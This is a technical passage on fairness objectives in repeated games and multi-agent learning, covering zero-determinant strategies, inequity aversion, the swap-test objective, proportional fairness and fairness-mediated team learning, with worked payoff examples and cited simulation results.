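A simple example shows how a pair can end up at mutual defection. Suppose X and Y each cooperate half the time, whatever the other does, so both earn 0.5. Y now tries cooperating only 40% of the time. This raises Y's payoff to 0.6 and lowers X's to 0.3, so Y keeps the change. X closes the gap by also cooperating 40% of the time, and both earn 0.4. Y can gain by cutting back again, and repeating these steps moves the pair down the diagonal towards mutual defection.

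If X had been playing tit-for-tat, the payoffs would also have started at ½ each, giving X's objective the same value. But Y would have earned 0.4 by cooperating 40% of the time and 0.6 by cooperating 60% of the time, so it would have moved up the diagonal instead. The fairness objective has the same value whether X's strategy equalises payoffs only against Y's current strategy or against every strategy Y might adopt, even though this difference determines whether a selfish Y gains by cooperating.

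### Enforcing equal payoffs alone

Strategies that equalise payoffs against every opponent are a special case of Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies. In the undiscounted prisoner's dilemma, X can choose numbers α, β and γ, within limits, and enforce

απ_X + βπ_Y + γ = 0

whatever Y does. Equal payoffs correspond to α = 1, β = −1 and γ = 0. Authors call a strategy that enforces this relation a fair zero-determinant strategy.

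Tit-for-tat belongs to a family of strategies that equalize the two players' long-run payoffs. Their response probabilities are (1, 1 − k, k, 0), where k is above 0 and at most 1. X switches from cooperation to defection only after a round in which it cooperated alone, and it does so with probability k. It switches back only after a round in which Y cooperated alone, also with probability k. Over a long game the switches in the two directions must balance, as in Akin's proof, so the outcomes CD and DC are equally frequent and the players earn the same. With k = 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat, and with a smaller k, X responds more slowly.

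If payoffs are always equal, Y's payoff is half the joint payoff. A selfish Y can therefore raise its payoff only by raising the joint payoff, so it acts like an efficiency-minded learner although its objective has not changed. In the running example, Y does best to cooperate in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, −1, 9, 0), Y does best against tit-for-tat by defecting every other round, so the players take turns defecting and each averages 4 per round. X does not need to know which pattern is efficient, because Y has a reason to look for it.

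*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a selfish learner that faces a fixed strategy in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, −2, 5, 0). Against most strategies, the learner ends up always defecting. Against win-stay, lose-shift it learns to cooperate, but slowly, and the other player's payoff may fall for a while. Against tit-for-tat it learns quickly, and both payoffs rise throughout.

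The drawback of this control is that X no longer pursues a higher payoff itself. It has to keep to its strategy and rely on Y to move both players up the diagonal, which Y may fail to do if it searches only locally. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (4, 0, 5, 3), suppose that X plays tit-for-tat and Y always defects. Both earn 3, and both would earn 4 if Y always cooperated. But a single attempt at cooperation gives Y 0 in one round and 5 in the next, instead of 3 in both, so small changes to Y's strategy lower its payoff and Y keeps defecting.

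### What discounting rules out

In a prisoner's dilemma with discounting, X cannot enforce exactly equal payoffs. If Y always defects, X can never get ahead, so payoffs are equal only if X always defects too. Against a Y that always cooperates, X can never fall behind, so equal payoffs require X to always cooperate. X must choose its first move before it knows which Y it is facing, so it cannot meet both requirements. Without discounting, a single round has no weight, and the conflict disappears.

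*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) proves a general version of this result. In a symmetric game, either X can enforce equal payoffs with an unconditional strategy, which works for every λ, or X can enforce them only in the limit without discounting. The prisoner's dilemma is an example of the second case.

X can still limit the gap. If it cooperates in the first round with probability p₀ and then copies Y's previous move, its lead is (T − S)(1 − λ)(y − p₀). With p₀ = 1/2, the gap is at most (T − S)(1 − λ)/2, which is 0.0015 in the running example with λ = 0.999. No strategy can guarantee a smaller gap, because any strategy that cooperates in the first round with probability p₀ trails always-defect by at least (T − S)(1 − λ)p₀ and leads always-cooperate by at least (T − S)(1 − λ)(1 − p₀).

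Unequal relations are easier to enforce. Dimou and McAvoy consider relations of the form

κ − π_X = χ(κ − π_Y)

where κ lies between P and R. With χ = 1, κ cancels out and payoffs are equal. With χ above 1, the relation is extortionate if κ = P. It is "generous" if κ = R, because X then bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. In the running example, their formula for the lowest λ at which X can enforce the relation reduces to (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1), whatever the value of κ.

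| χ | Lowest λ | Average length of the game in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 0.97 | 32 |
| 1 | Only without discounting | Infinite |

X needs a longer game to enforce a payoff relation closer to equality. With λ = 0.999, X can enforce any χ above about 1.003.

A longer memory would not let X enforce any more relations. Dimou and McAvoy show that if a strategy with any length of memory enforces a relation, then a strategy that uses only the previous round enforces it too. This simpler strategy mixes two fixed ways of playing, and X sets the mix in each round based on Y's last action and X's own previous mix.

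### Learning to enforce equality when the game changes

In a stochastic game, the payoffs depend on a state that can change from round to round. McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues give a sufficient condition for X to enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs in such games, and turn that condition into a learning rule.

For equal payoffs in an ordinary repeated game without discounting, the condition is that some function ψ of X's action satisfies

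X's lead in this round = ψ(X's action now) − expected ψ(X's next action)

after every possible outcome. When the leads are added up over many rounds, the intermediate values of ψ cancel, and only the first and last remain. The total lead therefore stays bounded in expectation, and its average shrinks to zero. For tit-for-tat in the running example, ψ is 0 for cooperation and 3 for defection. If X cooperates while Y defects, X's lead in that round is 0 − 3 = −3, because X will defect in the next round. When Y next cooperates, X is still defecting, so its lead in that round is 3 − 0 = 3, which cancels the earlier deficit. The general condition lets ψ depend on the state as well and includes corrections for discounting.

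The learner in this model, which the paper calls an enforcer, uses one neural network for its strategy and another for ψ. After each round, it adjusts both to reduce the difference between the two sides of the condition. Satisfying the condition would equalise payoffs against any co-player, so the enforcer's co-players only have to supply varied experience and need not learn. Unlike the fairness-only learner, the enforcer does not measure its payoff gap against the current co-player.

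In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1) and λ = 0.99, the enforcer faced 100 random strategies, one after another. At first, an opponent could reach a wide region of payoff pairs against the enforcer's strategy. After training, this region had shrunk almost to the line between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, much as if the enforcer were playing tit-for-tat.

The method also worked in a donation game with three actions. Players could defect, lose 1 to give the other player 3, or lose 2.5 to give 4. If both players chose the second action, each earned 2, but if both chose the third, each earned only 1.5. The enforcer aimed only at equality, but this gave a selfish opponent a reason to choose the second action, which is the efficient one.

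Another experiment inserted rounds with nothing at stake between the rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. An enforcer that remembered only one round could still carry information across the gap by using its actions in the empty rounds as a record. On average over 100 runs, the payoffs of both the enforcer and a selfish learner rose. In some runs they stayed low because the selfish learner failed to reach the better outcome, even though the enforcer had already found a strategy that made cooperation profitable.

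The paper's example of a prisoner's dilemma with changing states is a coin game. Blue and red coins appear in turn. X owns the blue coins and Y owns the red ones. A player who cooperates picks up only coins of its own colour, while a player who defects tries to take every coin. A player who gets a coin gains b, and if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses c. If both reach for the same coin, one of them gets it at random.

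Each round favours one of the players, but their positions are symmetric over two rounds. In a blue round, X's expected lead is b if Y leaves the coin alone and −c/2 if Y reaches for it, whatever X does. In a red round, X's expected lead is −b if X leaves the coin alone and c/2 if X reaches for it, whatever Y does. X can therefore equalise payoffs by treating each red coin as Y treated the blue coin before it, as tit-for-tat does. An enforcer trained in this game with b = 1 and c = 2 also ended up close to the line of equal payoffs.

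### When tit-for-tat does not equalise

Copying works in the coin game because Y's action in a blue round changes the gap by the same amount as X's action in the next red round, in the opposite direction. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (Nakamura and Ueda, 2026) examines a wider class of games in which two states alternate. The payoffs averaged over the two states form a prisoner's dilemma, but those in each state need not. The paper proves that tit-for-tat does not always equalise payoffs in these games, and that some of them have no fair zero-determinant strategy.

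The following game is an example. Its average payoffs are those of the running example, and the players swap positions between the two states.

| Outcome (X's action first) | Payoffs in state 1 (X, Y) | Payoffs in state 2 (X, Y) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| CD | (1, 0) | (−3, 4) | (−1, 2) |
| DC | (4, −3) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| DD | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

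Suppose X plays tit-for-tat and Y repeats a four-round cycle, starting in state 1: cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate. Once the cycle is going, the outcomes are CC, CD, DD and DC. Y earns 2, 4, 1 and 1, an average of 2, while X averages −1. If Y always cooperated, it would earn only 1, so a selfish Y prefers to exploit tit-for-tat.

Nakamura and Ueda show that a fair zero-determinant strategy can exist only if X has an action, in at least one of the states, that never leaves it behind in that round, and likewise an action that never puts it ahead. X has neither in this game. In state 1, X is behind when the two actions match and ahead when they differ, and in state 2 the reverse is true, so Y's action decides who is ahead whatever X does.

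X can nevertheless equalise the expected payoffs by ignoring the past. If it cooperates with probability ¾ in state 1 and ¼ in state 2, its expected lead is ¼ in state 1 and −¼ in state 2, whatever Y does. This strategy is not zero-determinant, because the definition requires the leads to balance outcome by outcome, and here they balance only on average over X's random choices. A selfish Y does best against it by always cooperating, and each player then earns ¾ per round, less than the 1 each would earn from mutual cooperation.

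## When equal payoffs are a poor measure of fairness

The objective −|π_X − π_Y| compares what X and Y earn over the whole game. It does not account for when the payoffs arrive, how large they are or whether the players began in equal positions. Each omission can produce a ranking of outcomes that is hard to defend as fair.

### Equal in every round or over the whole game

When the players alternate in the running example, their payoffs differ by 3 in every round but even out over a long game. The table compares the long-run objective with one that averages the payoff gap in each round.

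| Pattern | Long-run payoffs (X, Y) | Long-run objective | Round-by-round objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual defection | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Alternation | (½, ½) | 0 | −3 |
| X always cooperates, Y always defects | (−1, 2) | −3 | −3 |

The long-run objective ranks alternation level with mutual cooperation, while the round-by-round objective ranks it level with permanent exploitation.

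The round-by-round objective rewards learner X for matching Y's action in every round. If Y tosses a coin each time, the expected gap is 1.5 per round whatever X does. With the long-run objective, X could reach a gap of zero by also cooperating half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, −1, 9, 0), alternation gives both players 4 on average but creates a gap of 10 in each round. Permanent mutual defection scores better on the round-by-round objective because it creates no gap, even though both players earn 0.

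The long-run objective has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how long a player waits for its turn. Suppose that λ = 0.999, that X cooperates alone for the first 693 rounds and that Y cooperates alone from then on. The game has an even chance of lasting beyond round 693, so the expected payoffs are practically equal. But in half of all games, play ends before Y has cooperated at all.

A compromise is to compare payoffs over a fading memory. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this when they trained groups of five agents to play small video games. One agent might pick an apple now and another a few steps later, so a comparison at each step would register inequality even if both picked equally many. They therefore kept a running total for each agent,

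e_t = m·e_{t−1} + r_t

where r_t is the agent's reward at step t and m, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old rewards fade. Each agent could see everyone's running total, and its learning signal was its own reward minus penalties for the differences between the totals.

In the running example, the gap after each round settles at 3/(1 + m) under this rule when the players alternate. If one player always exploits the other, the gap grows to 3/(1 − m).

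| m | Gap under alternation | Gap under permanent exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 300 |

With m = 0, the rule is the round-by-round comparison. With m = 0.9, the penalty for alternating every round is about a twentieth of the penalty for permanent exploitation. If the players swap roles every ten rounds instead, the gap peaks at 14.5, almost half the gap under permanent exploitation. So m determines how slowly players can take turns before this counts as exploitation under the rule. Because the rule sums rewards without averaging them, a larger m also increases the penalty for lasting inequality relative to the agent's own reward.

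Hughes and colleagues used separate penalties for earning less than others and for earning more, and tested them in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river, which earns them nothing. In Harvest (not the plant-picking game of Peysakhovich and Lerer), apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and never regrow in an area the agents have stripped. Agents could also fine each other by giving up some of their own reward. Purely selfish agents did badly in both games.

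A penalty for being ahead improved results in Cleanup if enough agents had it, while a penalty for being behind did not. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined those who took too much. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to timing. Overharvesting creates inequality at once, but its damage appears much later, so the penalty gives a learner an early signal of the problem.

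A later paper, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, criticises methods that adjust rewards to promote fairness because they often reward fair behaviour in the moment and neglect fairness over the whole game. Its own objective applies a measure of fairness to the agents' expected long-run payoffs.

### Adding a concern for one's own payoff

The two penalties come from Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. For two players, it is

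U_X = π_X − α · max(π_Y − π_X, 0) − β · max(π_X − π_Y, 0)

X values its own payoff, but loses α for each unit it is behind and β for each unit it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α is larger than β. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Like the pure fairness objective, U_X changes its payoff weights when X overtakes Y. The weights on X's and Y's payoffs are (1 + α, −α) when X is behind and (1 − β, β) when it is ahead. A selfish learner has α = β = 0. With β = ½, X gives both payoffs equal weight when it is ahead, so it acts like an efficiency-minded learner until Y catches up. If α and β both grow without limit, only the pure fairness objective remains.

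For moderate values of α and β, the first term distinguishes between outcomes in which both players receive the same payoff. In the running example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to X and mutual defection is worth 0, whereas the pure fairness objective gives both a value of 0.

The first term can also prevent levelling down. Against the extortionate strategy that always gives Y twice X's payoff, a learner that cares only about fairness stops cooperating. If X cooperates in a share x of rounds, its payoff and the gap are both 0.6x, so its Fehr and Schmidt utility is 0.6x(1 − α). X therefore cooperates fully if α is below 1 and stops cooperating if α is above 1.

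### Fairness as a substitute for patience

Applied to each round of the donation game, Fehr and Schmidt's utility gives X the following values for the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD:

(b − c, −c − α(b + c), b − β(b + c), 0)

Suppose that both players use grim trigger, so that a single defection ends cooperation for good. If X keeps cooperating, it gets b − c per round. If it defects, it gets b − β(b + c) once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if

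b − c ≥ (1 − λ)(b − β(b + c))

which rearranges to

λ ≥ (c − β(b + c))/(b − β(b + c))

for β up to c/(b + c). Above that value, X prefers to cooperate with a cooperator even in a single round. The condition is the same if X applies its penalties to long-run payoffs, because defecting creates only one gap and nothing later offsets it.

The average length of a game is 1/(1 − λ) rounds, so the condition also means that the game must last at least (b − β(b + c))/(b − c) rounds on average. With b = 2 and c = 1, this minimum is 2 − 3β rounds.

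| β | Lowest λ | Average length in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.0 |

Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012), in *Patience or Fairness?*, call fairness a "substitute" for time discounting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because players who care about fairness can sustain cooperation with less patience. In the donation game, each additional 0.1 of β reduces the expected number of rounds needed to sustain cooperation by 0.3. Both players must meet the condition, so the lower β determines how much patience the pair needs. Duffy and Muñoz-García also find that players can sustain cooperation over a wider range of parameters if they know each other's preferences.

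Only the dislike of being ahead affects the condition. The parameter α, which measures the dislike of being behind, does not appear in it because a player who defects against a cooperator is never behind.

An altruist with weights (1, θ) needs the same patience if θ = β/(1 − β), as long as it is willing to carry out the threat. The two motives affect this willingness differently. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1), an altruist with θ = 0.4 will not carry out the threat. A player with the corresponding β of 2/7 gains as little from defecting as the altruist, but cooperating with a defector would lower its payoff and put it behind. It therefore carries out the threat, and cooperation is stable for any λ of at least 0.22.

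The same reluctance to fall behind keeps mutual defection stable however large β is. An earlier working paper, *Patience or Fairness?* by Duffy and Munoz-Garcia (2009), shows that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of the one-shot game if at least one player cares too little about inequality. When both care enough, the donation game becomes a kind of stag hunt, with a second equilibrium at mutual cooperation. In the running example, X then cooperates only if it thinks the probability that Y will cooperate is above

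(1 + 3α)/(3α + 3β)

With β = ½, this threshold is 0.67 for α = 0 and 0.89 for α = 1. So a stronger dislike of being behind makes it harder for players to start cooperating, but it does not change how patient they must be to continue.

If the efficient pattern is alternation, it again matters whether X compares payoffs in every round or over the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, −1, 9, 0), a player who applies the penalties in every round values alternation at 4 − 5(α + β) and mutual cooperation at 3, and so prefers alternation only if α + β is below 0.2. A player who applies them to long-run payoffs values alternation at 4, whatever α and β are.

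### Players in unequal positions

In all these games, the two players have the same options and payoffs. Suppose instead that X's cooperation gives Y a benefit of b_X = 2, that Y's cooperation gives X a benefit of b_Y = 5, and that cooperating costs either player c = 1. If X cooperates in a share x of rounds and Y in a share y, then

π_X = 5y − x and π_Y = 2x − y

Mutual cooperation pays X 4 and Y 1. Payoffs are equal only if X cooperates twice as often as Y. In the best equal outcome, X cooperates in every round and Y in every second round, and each averages 1.5 per round.

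If Y is fairness-minded and both players are cooperating, Y will therefore hold back half of its donations. Y gains 0.5 per round and X loses 2.5, so the joint payoff falls from 5 to 3. X now donates twice as often as Y.

McAvoy and colleagues argue that equal payoffs are not necessarily fair in an asymmetric game. When both players cooperate, they take the same action and make the same sacrifice, so a split of 4 and 1 can count as fair. Their alternative objective compares the players' payoffs with what they would earn if they swapped strategies:

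V_F = −½|π_X(p, q) − π_X(q, p)| − ½|π_Y(p, q) − π_Y(q, p)|

Here π_X(p, q) is X's payoff when X plays p and Y plays q, and π_X(q, p) is X's payoff after they swap strategies. If the swap would change neither player's payoff, V_F is zero.

| Pattern | Payoffs (X, Y) | Payoffs after the swap | Equal-payoff objective | Swap objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | −3 | 0 |
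| Alternation | (2, ½) | (2, ½) | −1.5 | 0 |
| X always cooperates, Y half the time | (1.5, 1.5) | (4.5, 0) | 0 | −2.25 |
| Both always defect | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Swapping strategies exchanges x and y, so in this game the swap objective equals −4.5|x − y|. It is zero when the players cooperate equally often. In a symmetric game, equal cooperation means equal payoffs, and the swap objective reduces to −|π_X − π_Y|.

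The swap test also partly avoids the need to measure both players' payoffs in a common unit, because it compares each player's payoff only with another of that player's own payoffs. Multiplying all of Y's payoffs by a positive constant or adding a constant to them therefore never changes whether an outcome passes the test, although rescaling does affect how the objective ranks outcomes that fail it.

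McAvoy and colleagues tested the objective in this game as one part of a learner that also pursues the joint payoff once the outcome is close to fair. They paired it with a selfish learner and started from 100,000 random pairs of strategies. More than 99% of runs ended in mutual cooperation, with payoffs of 4 and 1, which is both efficient and fair by the swap test. A version that judged fairness by equal payoffs did better against a selfish learner than another selfish learner did, but worse than the swap-test version. Mutual cooperation leaves a gap of 3 between the payoffs, so the equal-payoff version keeps adjusting its strategy to close it.

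Players can swap strategies only if their actions correspond to each other. McAvoy and colleagues therefore restrict the test to "weakly asymmetric" games, in which the players' actions can be matched so that both rank the outcomes as they would in some symmetric game. In the battle of the sexes, one player prefers a fight and the other a ballet, but both would rather go out together. The first player's "fight" corresponds to the second player's "ballet", since each is that player's favourite. If both go to the fight and then swap strategies, they both go to the ballet. Always going to the fight therefore fails the test, while alternating between the two events passes.

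The test does not apply if the players have different numbers of actions or if no such matching exists. For example, an employer who sets a wage and a worker who chooses how hard to work have no obvious way to trade places. In a few games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, two matchings work equally well, and the test does not determine which to use.

Weak asymmetry concerns only the order in which players rank outcomes, so the test can also miss unequal sacrifices. Suppose each player's cooperation gives the other 5, but cooperating lowers X's own payoff by 1 and Y's by 4. Mutual cooperation again gives X 4 and Y 1, and both players rank the four outcomes in the same order. Under the swap test, mutual cooperation again counts as perfectly fair, although Y now gives up four times as much as X, so the argument that both make the same sacrifice no longer supports this result.

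### Raising the lowest payoff or the product

The swap test still gives mutual defection the best possible score, as the equal-payoff objective does. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a standard can lead to. The paper's learners play the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a fixed sum and a responder can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Each learner keeps one table of estimates for its own payoff and another for fairness, and chooses actions by a weighted average of the two. It earns a fairness reward in each round where both payoffs are exactly equal.

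When the learners were rewarded only for fairness, proposers always offered half. But responders were about as likely to demand 80% as to accept half, because a refusal left both players with zero, which earned the same fairness reward as an equal split. When payoff and fairness had equal weight, the players reached equal splits and responders demanded less, often setting a threshold of 30% so that an occasional low offer would not lead to a refusal.

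The reward also doesn't capture equality over time. If a proposer offered 30% in three rounds out of five and 80% in the other two, and the responder accepted each time, both would average half, but neither would earn a fairness reward.

A player with maximin preferences tries to raise the lower of the two payoffs, so it prefers an equal split to a refusal. For two players,

min(π_X, π_Y) = ½(π_X + π_Y) − ½|π_X − π_Y|

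The maximin objective gives equal weight to the joint payoff and the fairness objective. It equals Fehr and Schmidt's utility with α = 0 and β = 1. A maximin player X tries to raise only its own payoff when it is behind and only Y's payoff when it is ahead. Against the extortionate strategy, X cooperates fully and earns 0.6 while Y earns 1.2, because cooperating less would lower X's payoff as well as Y's.

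In the asymmetric donation game, maximin ranks the equal split of 1.5 each above mutual cooperation at (4, 1). Moving from mutual cooperation to the equal split, X loses 2.5 and Y gains 0.5. The ranking would be the same for any larger loss to X, as long as X did not fall below Y.

Proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the payoffs, takes the size of the loss into account. Moving from (4, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) lowers X's payoff by 62.5% and raises Y's by 50%. The percentage changes add up to less than zero, so (4, 1) remains the proportionally fair outcome. If b_X is 1.5 instead of 2, mutual cooperation gives (4, 0.5), and the product is highest when Y holds back 15% of its donations. This gives (3.25, 0.65), which lies between the efficient outcome and the equal one.

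These calculations measure payoffs relative to mutual defection. They compare only outcomes in which both players earn more than they would from mutual defection, because the product requires positive payoffs.

Proportional fairness also depends on whether one compares payoffs from a single round or long-run averages. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, 1, 8, 2), the product of the players' payoffs in a single round is 9 if both cooperate and 8 if only one does. But players who take turns defecting average 4.5 each, which gives a product of 20.25.

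*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* compared groups of seven agents in a version of Cleanup. All agents in a group maximised the same objective, either the product of their long-run payoffs or the sum. By the end of training, groups that maximised the product collected about 120 apples per episode, in fairly equal shares. Groups that maximised the sum collected about 40, and only two of their agents learned to harvest.

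The second group did worse by its own standard, so the result reflects how well the agents learned rather than which outcome their objective favours. An agent that maximises the sum is credited for every apple the others pick, whether or not it helped, which makes it hard to learn which of its own actions are useful. When agents maximise the product, the learning rule divides each agent's gains by that agent's expected long-run payoff, which gives more weight to gains for agents who expect little. The experiment used short episodes of 100 steps, and according to the paper, seven agents put little pressure on the supply of apples. The paper suggests testing larger groups with scarcer apples, and stronger learning algorithms for the agents that maximise the sum.

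## Combining efficiency and fairness in one learner

In the running example, an efficiency-minded learner leaves mutual defection, but a selfish partner then usually exploits it. A fairness-minded learner avoids exploitation but has no reason to leave mutual defection. McAvoy and colleagues give one learner both objectives, and the current payoff gap determines which one it uses. They call this rule fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL).

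### The switching rule

At each learning step, an FMTL learner X does the following:

1. It compares the long-run payoffs π_X and π_Y under the current strategies.
2. It chooses the joint payoff π_X + π_Y as its objective with probability ω = exp(−(π_X − π_Y)²/(2σ²)), and the fairness objective −|π_X − π_Y| with probability 1 − ω.
3. It generates a nearby strategy by local search.
4. It adopts this strategy if it gives the chosen objective a higher value, and otherwise keeps its old one.

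X judges each change only by the objective chosen for that step. It may accept a change that raises the joint payoff but widens the gap, and at the next step accept one that narrows the gap but lowers the joint payoff.

σ is X's tolerance for inequality, in units of payoff. With σ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 gives ω = e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so X pursues the joint payoff in about three steps out of five. A gap of 0.3 gives ω = e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.01, so X pursues equality almost every time. The two objectives are equally likely when the gap is about 1.18σ.

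| Payoff gap | ω for σ = 0.01 | ω for σ = 0.1 | ω for σ = 0.25 | ω for σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.92 | > 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

As σ grows, FMTL approaches pure efficiency-mindedness. With σ = 3, X would pursue the joint payoff in three steps out of five even under full exploitation, where the gap is 3. As σ shrinks towards zero, X pursues fairness at any noticeable gap. But ω is 1 for every σ when payoffs are exactly equal. A learner with a tiny σ therefore puts equality first and tries to raise the joint payoff only when payoffs are equal and the fairness objective can't improve.

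Like FMTL, the extortionate learner described earlier switches between two objectives. It switches at a sharp threshold and aims for twice its partner's payoff, whereas FMTL switches gradually and aims for equal payoffs.

Since X's objective keeps changing, no single quantity has to rise as it learns, and X may never settle. Suppose Y always defects in the running example and never revises its strategy. When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so X starts to cooperate to raise the joint payoff. If X cooperates in a share x of rounds, the gap between their payoffs is 3x, and X soon cooperates less to reduce it. With σ = 0.1, X is equally likely to pursue either objective when it cooperates in about 4% of rounds, which lowers its payoff by 0.04 per round. X never stops revising, because it can always improve on at least one objective. But a selfish Y does revise its strategy, and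 every run that McAvoy and colleagues simulated ended.

### How it escapes mutual defection

These continual changes in strategy help X find one that rewards cooperation. In the simulations, each trial strategy shifts every entry of the current one by a separate random amount. While Y always defects, p_CC and p_DC do not affect the payoffs, but they still shift at random each time X accepts a change.

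The fairness objective keeps X from cooperating often with a defector, while p_CC and p_DC, X's probabilities of cooperating after Y has cooperated, can drift upwards. Eventually they exceed X's probabilities of cooperating after Y has defected by more than c/b = 1/2, and a selfish Y then gets a higher payoff by cooperating.

The table shows a possible path for σ = 0.1 and no discounting. X's four response probabilities are in the order p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD.

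| Stage | X's strategy | Y cooperates in | Payoffs (X, Y) | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0% of rounds | (0, 0) | 1 |
| X begins to cooperate | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0% | (−0.10, 0.20) | 0.01 |
| X narrows the gap | (0.2, 0.05, 0.2, 0.05) | 0% | (−0.05, 0.10) | 0.32 |
| X's unused entries have drifted upwards | (0.6, 0.05, 0.6, 0.05) | 0% | (−0.05, 0.10) | 0.32 |
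| Y tries cooperating | (0.6, 0.05, 0.6, 0.05) | 10% | (0.095, 0.11) | 0.99 |
| Y always cooperates | (0.6, 0.05, 0.6, 0.05) | 100% | (1.40, 0.20) | 0.00 |
| X closes the gap | (1, 0.05, 1, 0.05) | 100% | (1, 1) | 1 |

X's first step lowers its own payoff by 0.10, so a selfish learner would not take it. The resulting gap of 0.30 then makes X almost certain to pursue fairness, so it cooperates less with the defector. Over several more steps, p_CC and p_DC reach 0.6. Cooperating in one round out of ten now raises Y's payoff from 0.10 to 0.11, because each time Y cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 1.1 on average.

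As Y cooperates more, X moves ahead, and the fairness objective no longer holds X's cooperation down. X can now close the gap by cooperating more, which also raises the joint payoff. In the last row, Y would earn only 0.10 by always defecting, so it has no reason to leave mutual cooperation. (In a simulation, the players revise in random order, so the last three stages would overlap.)

In *Evolutionary (in)stability of selfish learning in repeated games*, an earlier version of the same study, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) traced an escape that follows this order. X first accepts losses to raise the joint payoff, Y keeps defecting, and X repeatedly corrects the payoff gap until its strategy makes cooperation profitable for Y. The same sequence of trial strategies would not have affected two selfish learners.

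Pairs with one FMTL learner reliably escaped mutual defection at every benefit-to-cost ratio in the simulations. The ratio affects how strongly X must reward cooperation. With b = 1.25 and c = 1, the difference between X's two responses must exceed 4/5, so X must play something close to tit-for-tat.

The final strategies varied widely from run to run, but in most runs both players always cooperated after mutual cooperation. This variety is to be expected, because once both players always cooperate, their responses to defection no longer affect the payoffs. If X becomes so lenient that Y can gain by defecting, a selfish Y will start to defect, and X will respond to the resulting payoff gap by becoming stricter.

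### Results against a selfish learner

McAvoy and colleagues paired FMTL with a selfish learner in the same eight games as the selfish pairs. Payoffs were approximately equal in more than 99% of runs in every game. The table compares how often these pairs and the selfish pairs reached an approximately efficient outcome.

| Game (R, S, T, P) | Efficient pattern | FMTL and selfish | Two selfish learners |
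|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (1, −1, 2, 0) | Mutual cooperation | > 99% | 6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 0, 5, 3) | Mutual cooperation | 20% | 3% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, −1, 9, 0) | One cooperates per round | > 99% | 5% |
| Stag hunt (5, 1, 4, 2) | Mutual cooperation | 90% | 63% |
| Stag hunt (4, 0, 3, 2) | Mutual cooperation | 60% | 38% |
| Snowdrift (3, 0, 4, −1) | Mutual cooperation | 98% | 25% |
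| Snowdrift (3, 0, 9, −1) | One cooperates per round | > 99% | > 99% |
| Hero (1, 3, 2, 0) | One cooperates per round | > 99% | > 99% |

In three of these games, the joint payoff is highest when exactly one player cooperates in each round. To maximize both efficiency and fairness, the players must divide the two roles evenly, for example by alternating. FMTL finds such a division without prior information about whether R is above or below (S + T)/2.

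In the hero game and the snowdrift game with a large T, selfish pairs already reach the highest joint payoff, so FMTL mainly equalizes the two players' payoffs. It slightly lowers the average payoff in this snowdrift game because a few more runs end in mutual cooperation, which is fair but gives each player 3 instead of 4.5. In the harmony game with payoffs (1, 2, 0.5, 0), selfish pairs end up in mutual cooperation and earn 1 each, while more than 99% of pairs with an FMTL learner alternate and earn 1.25 each.

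FMTL does worst in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (4, 0, 5, 3). If only one player switches from mutual defection to cooperation, the joint payoff falls and the players' payoffs become unequal, so the switch is worse for both efficiency and fairness. Once both players always defect, no combination of the two learning rules can get them to stop.

FMTL can make a pair less likely to end up in mutual defection. If Y ignores the past and cooperates with probability y, the joint payoff is 5 + 3y when X cooperates and 6 − y when X defects. An X pursuing the joint payoff cooperates if y is above 1/4, whereas a selfish X never does. But a selfish Y has often learned to cooperate less than this before X can make cooperation worthwhile, which may explain why only 20% of runs succeed.

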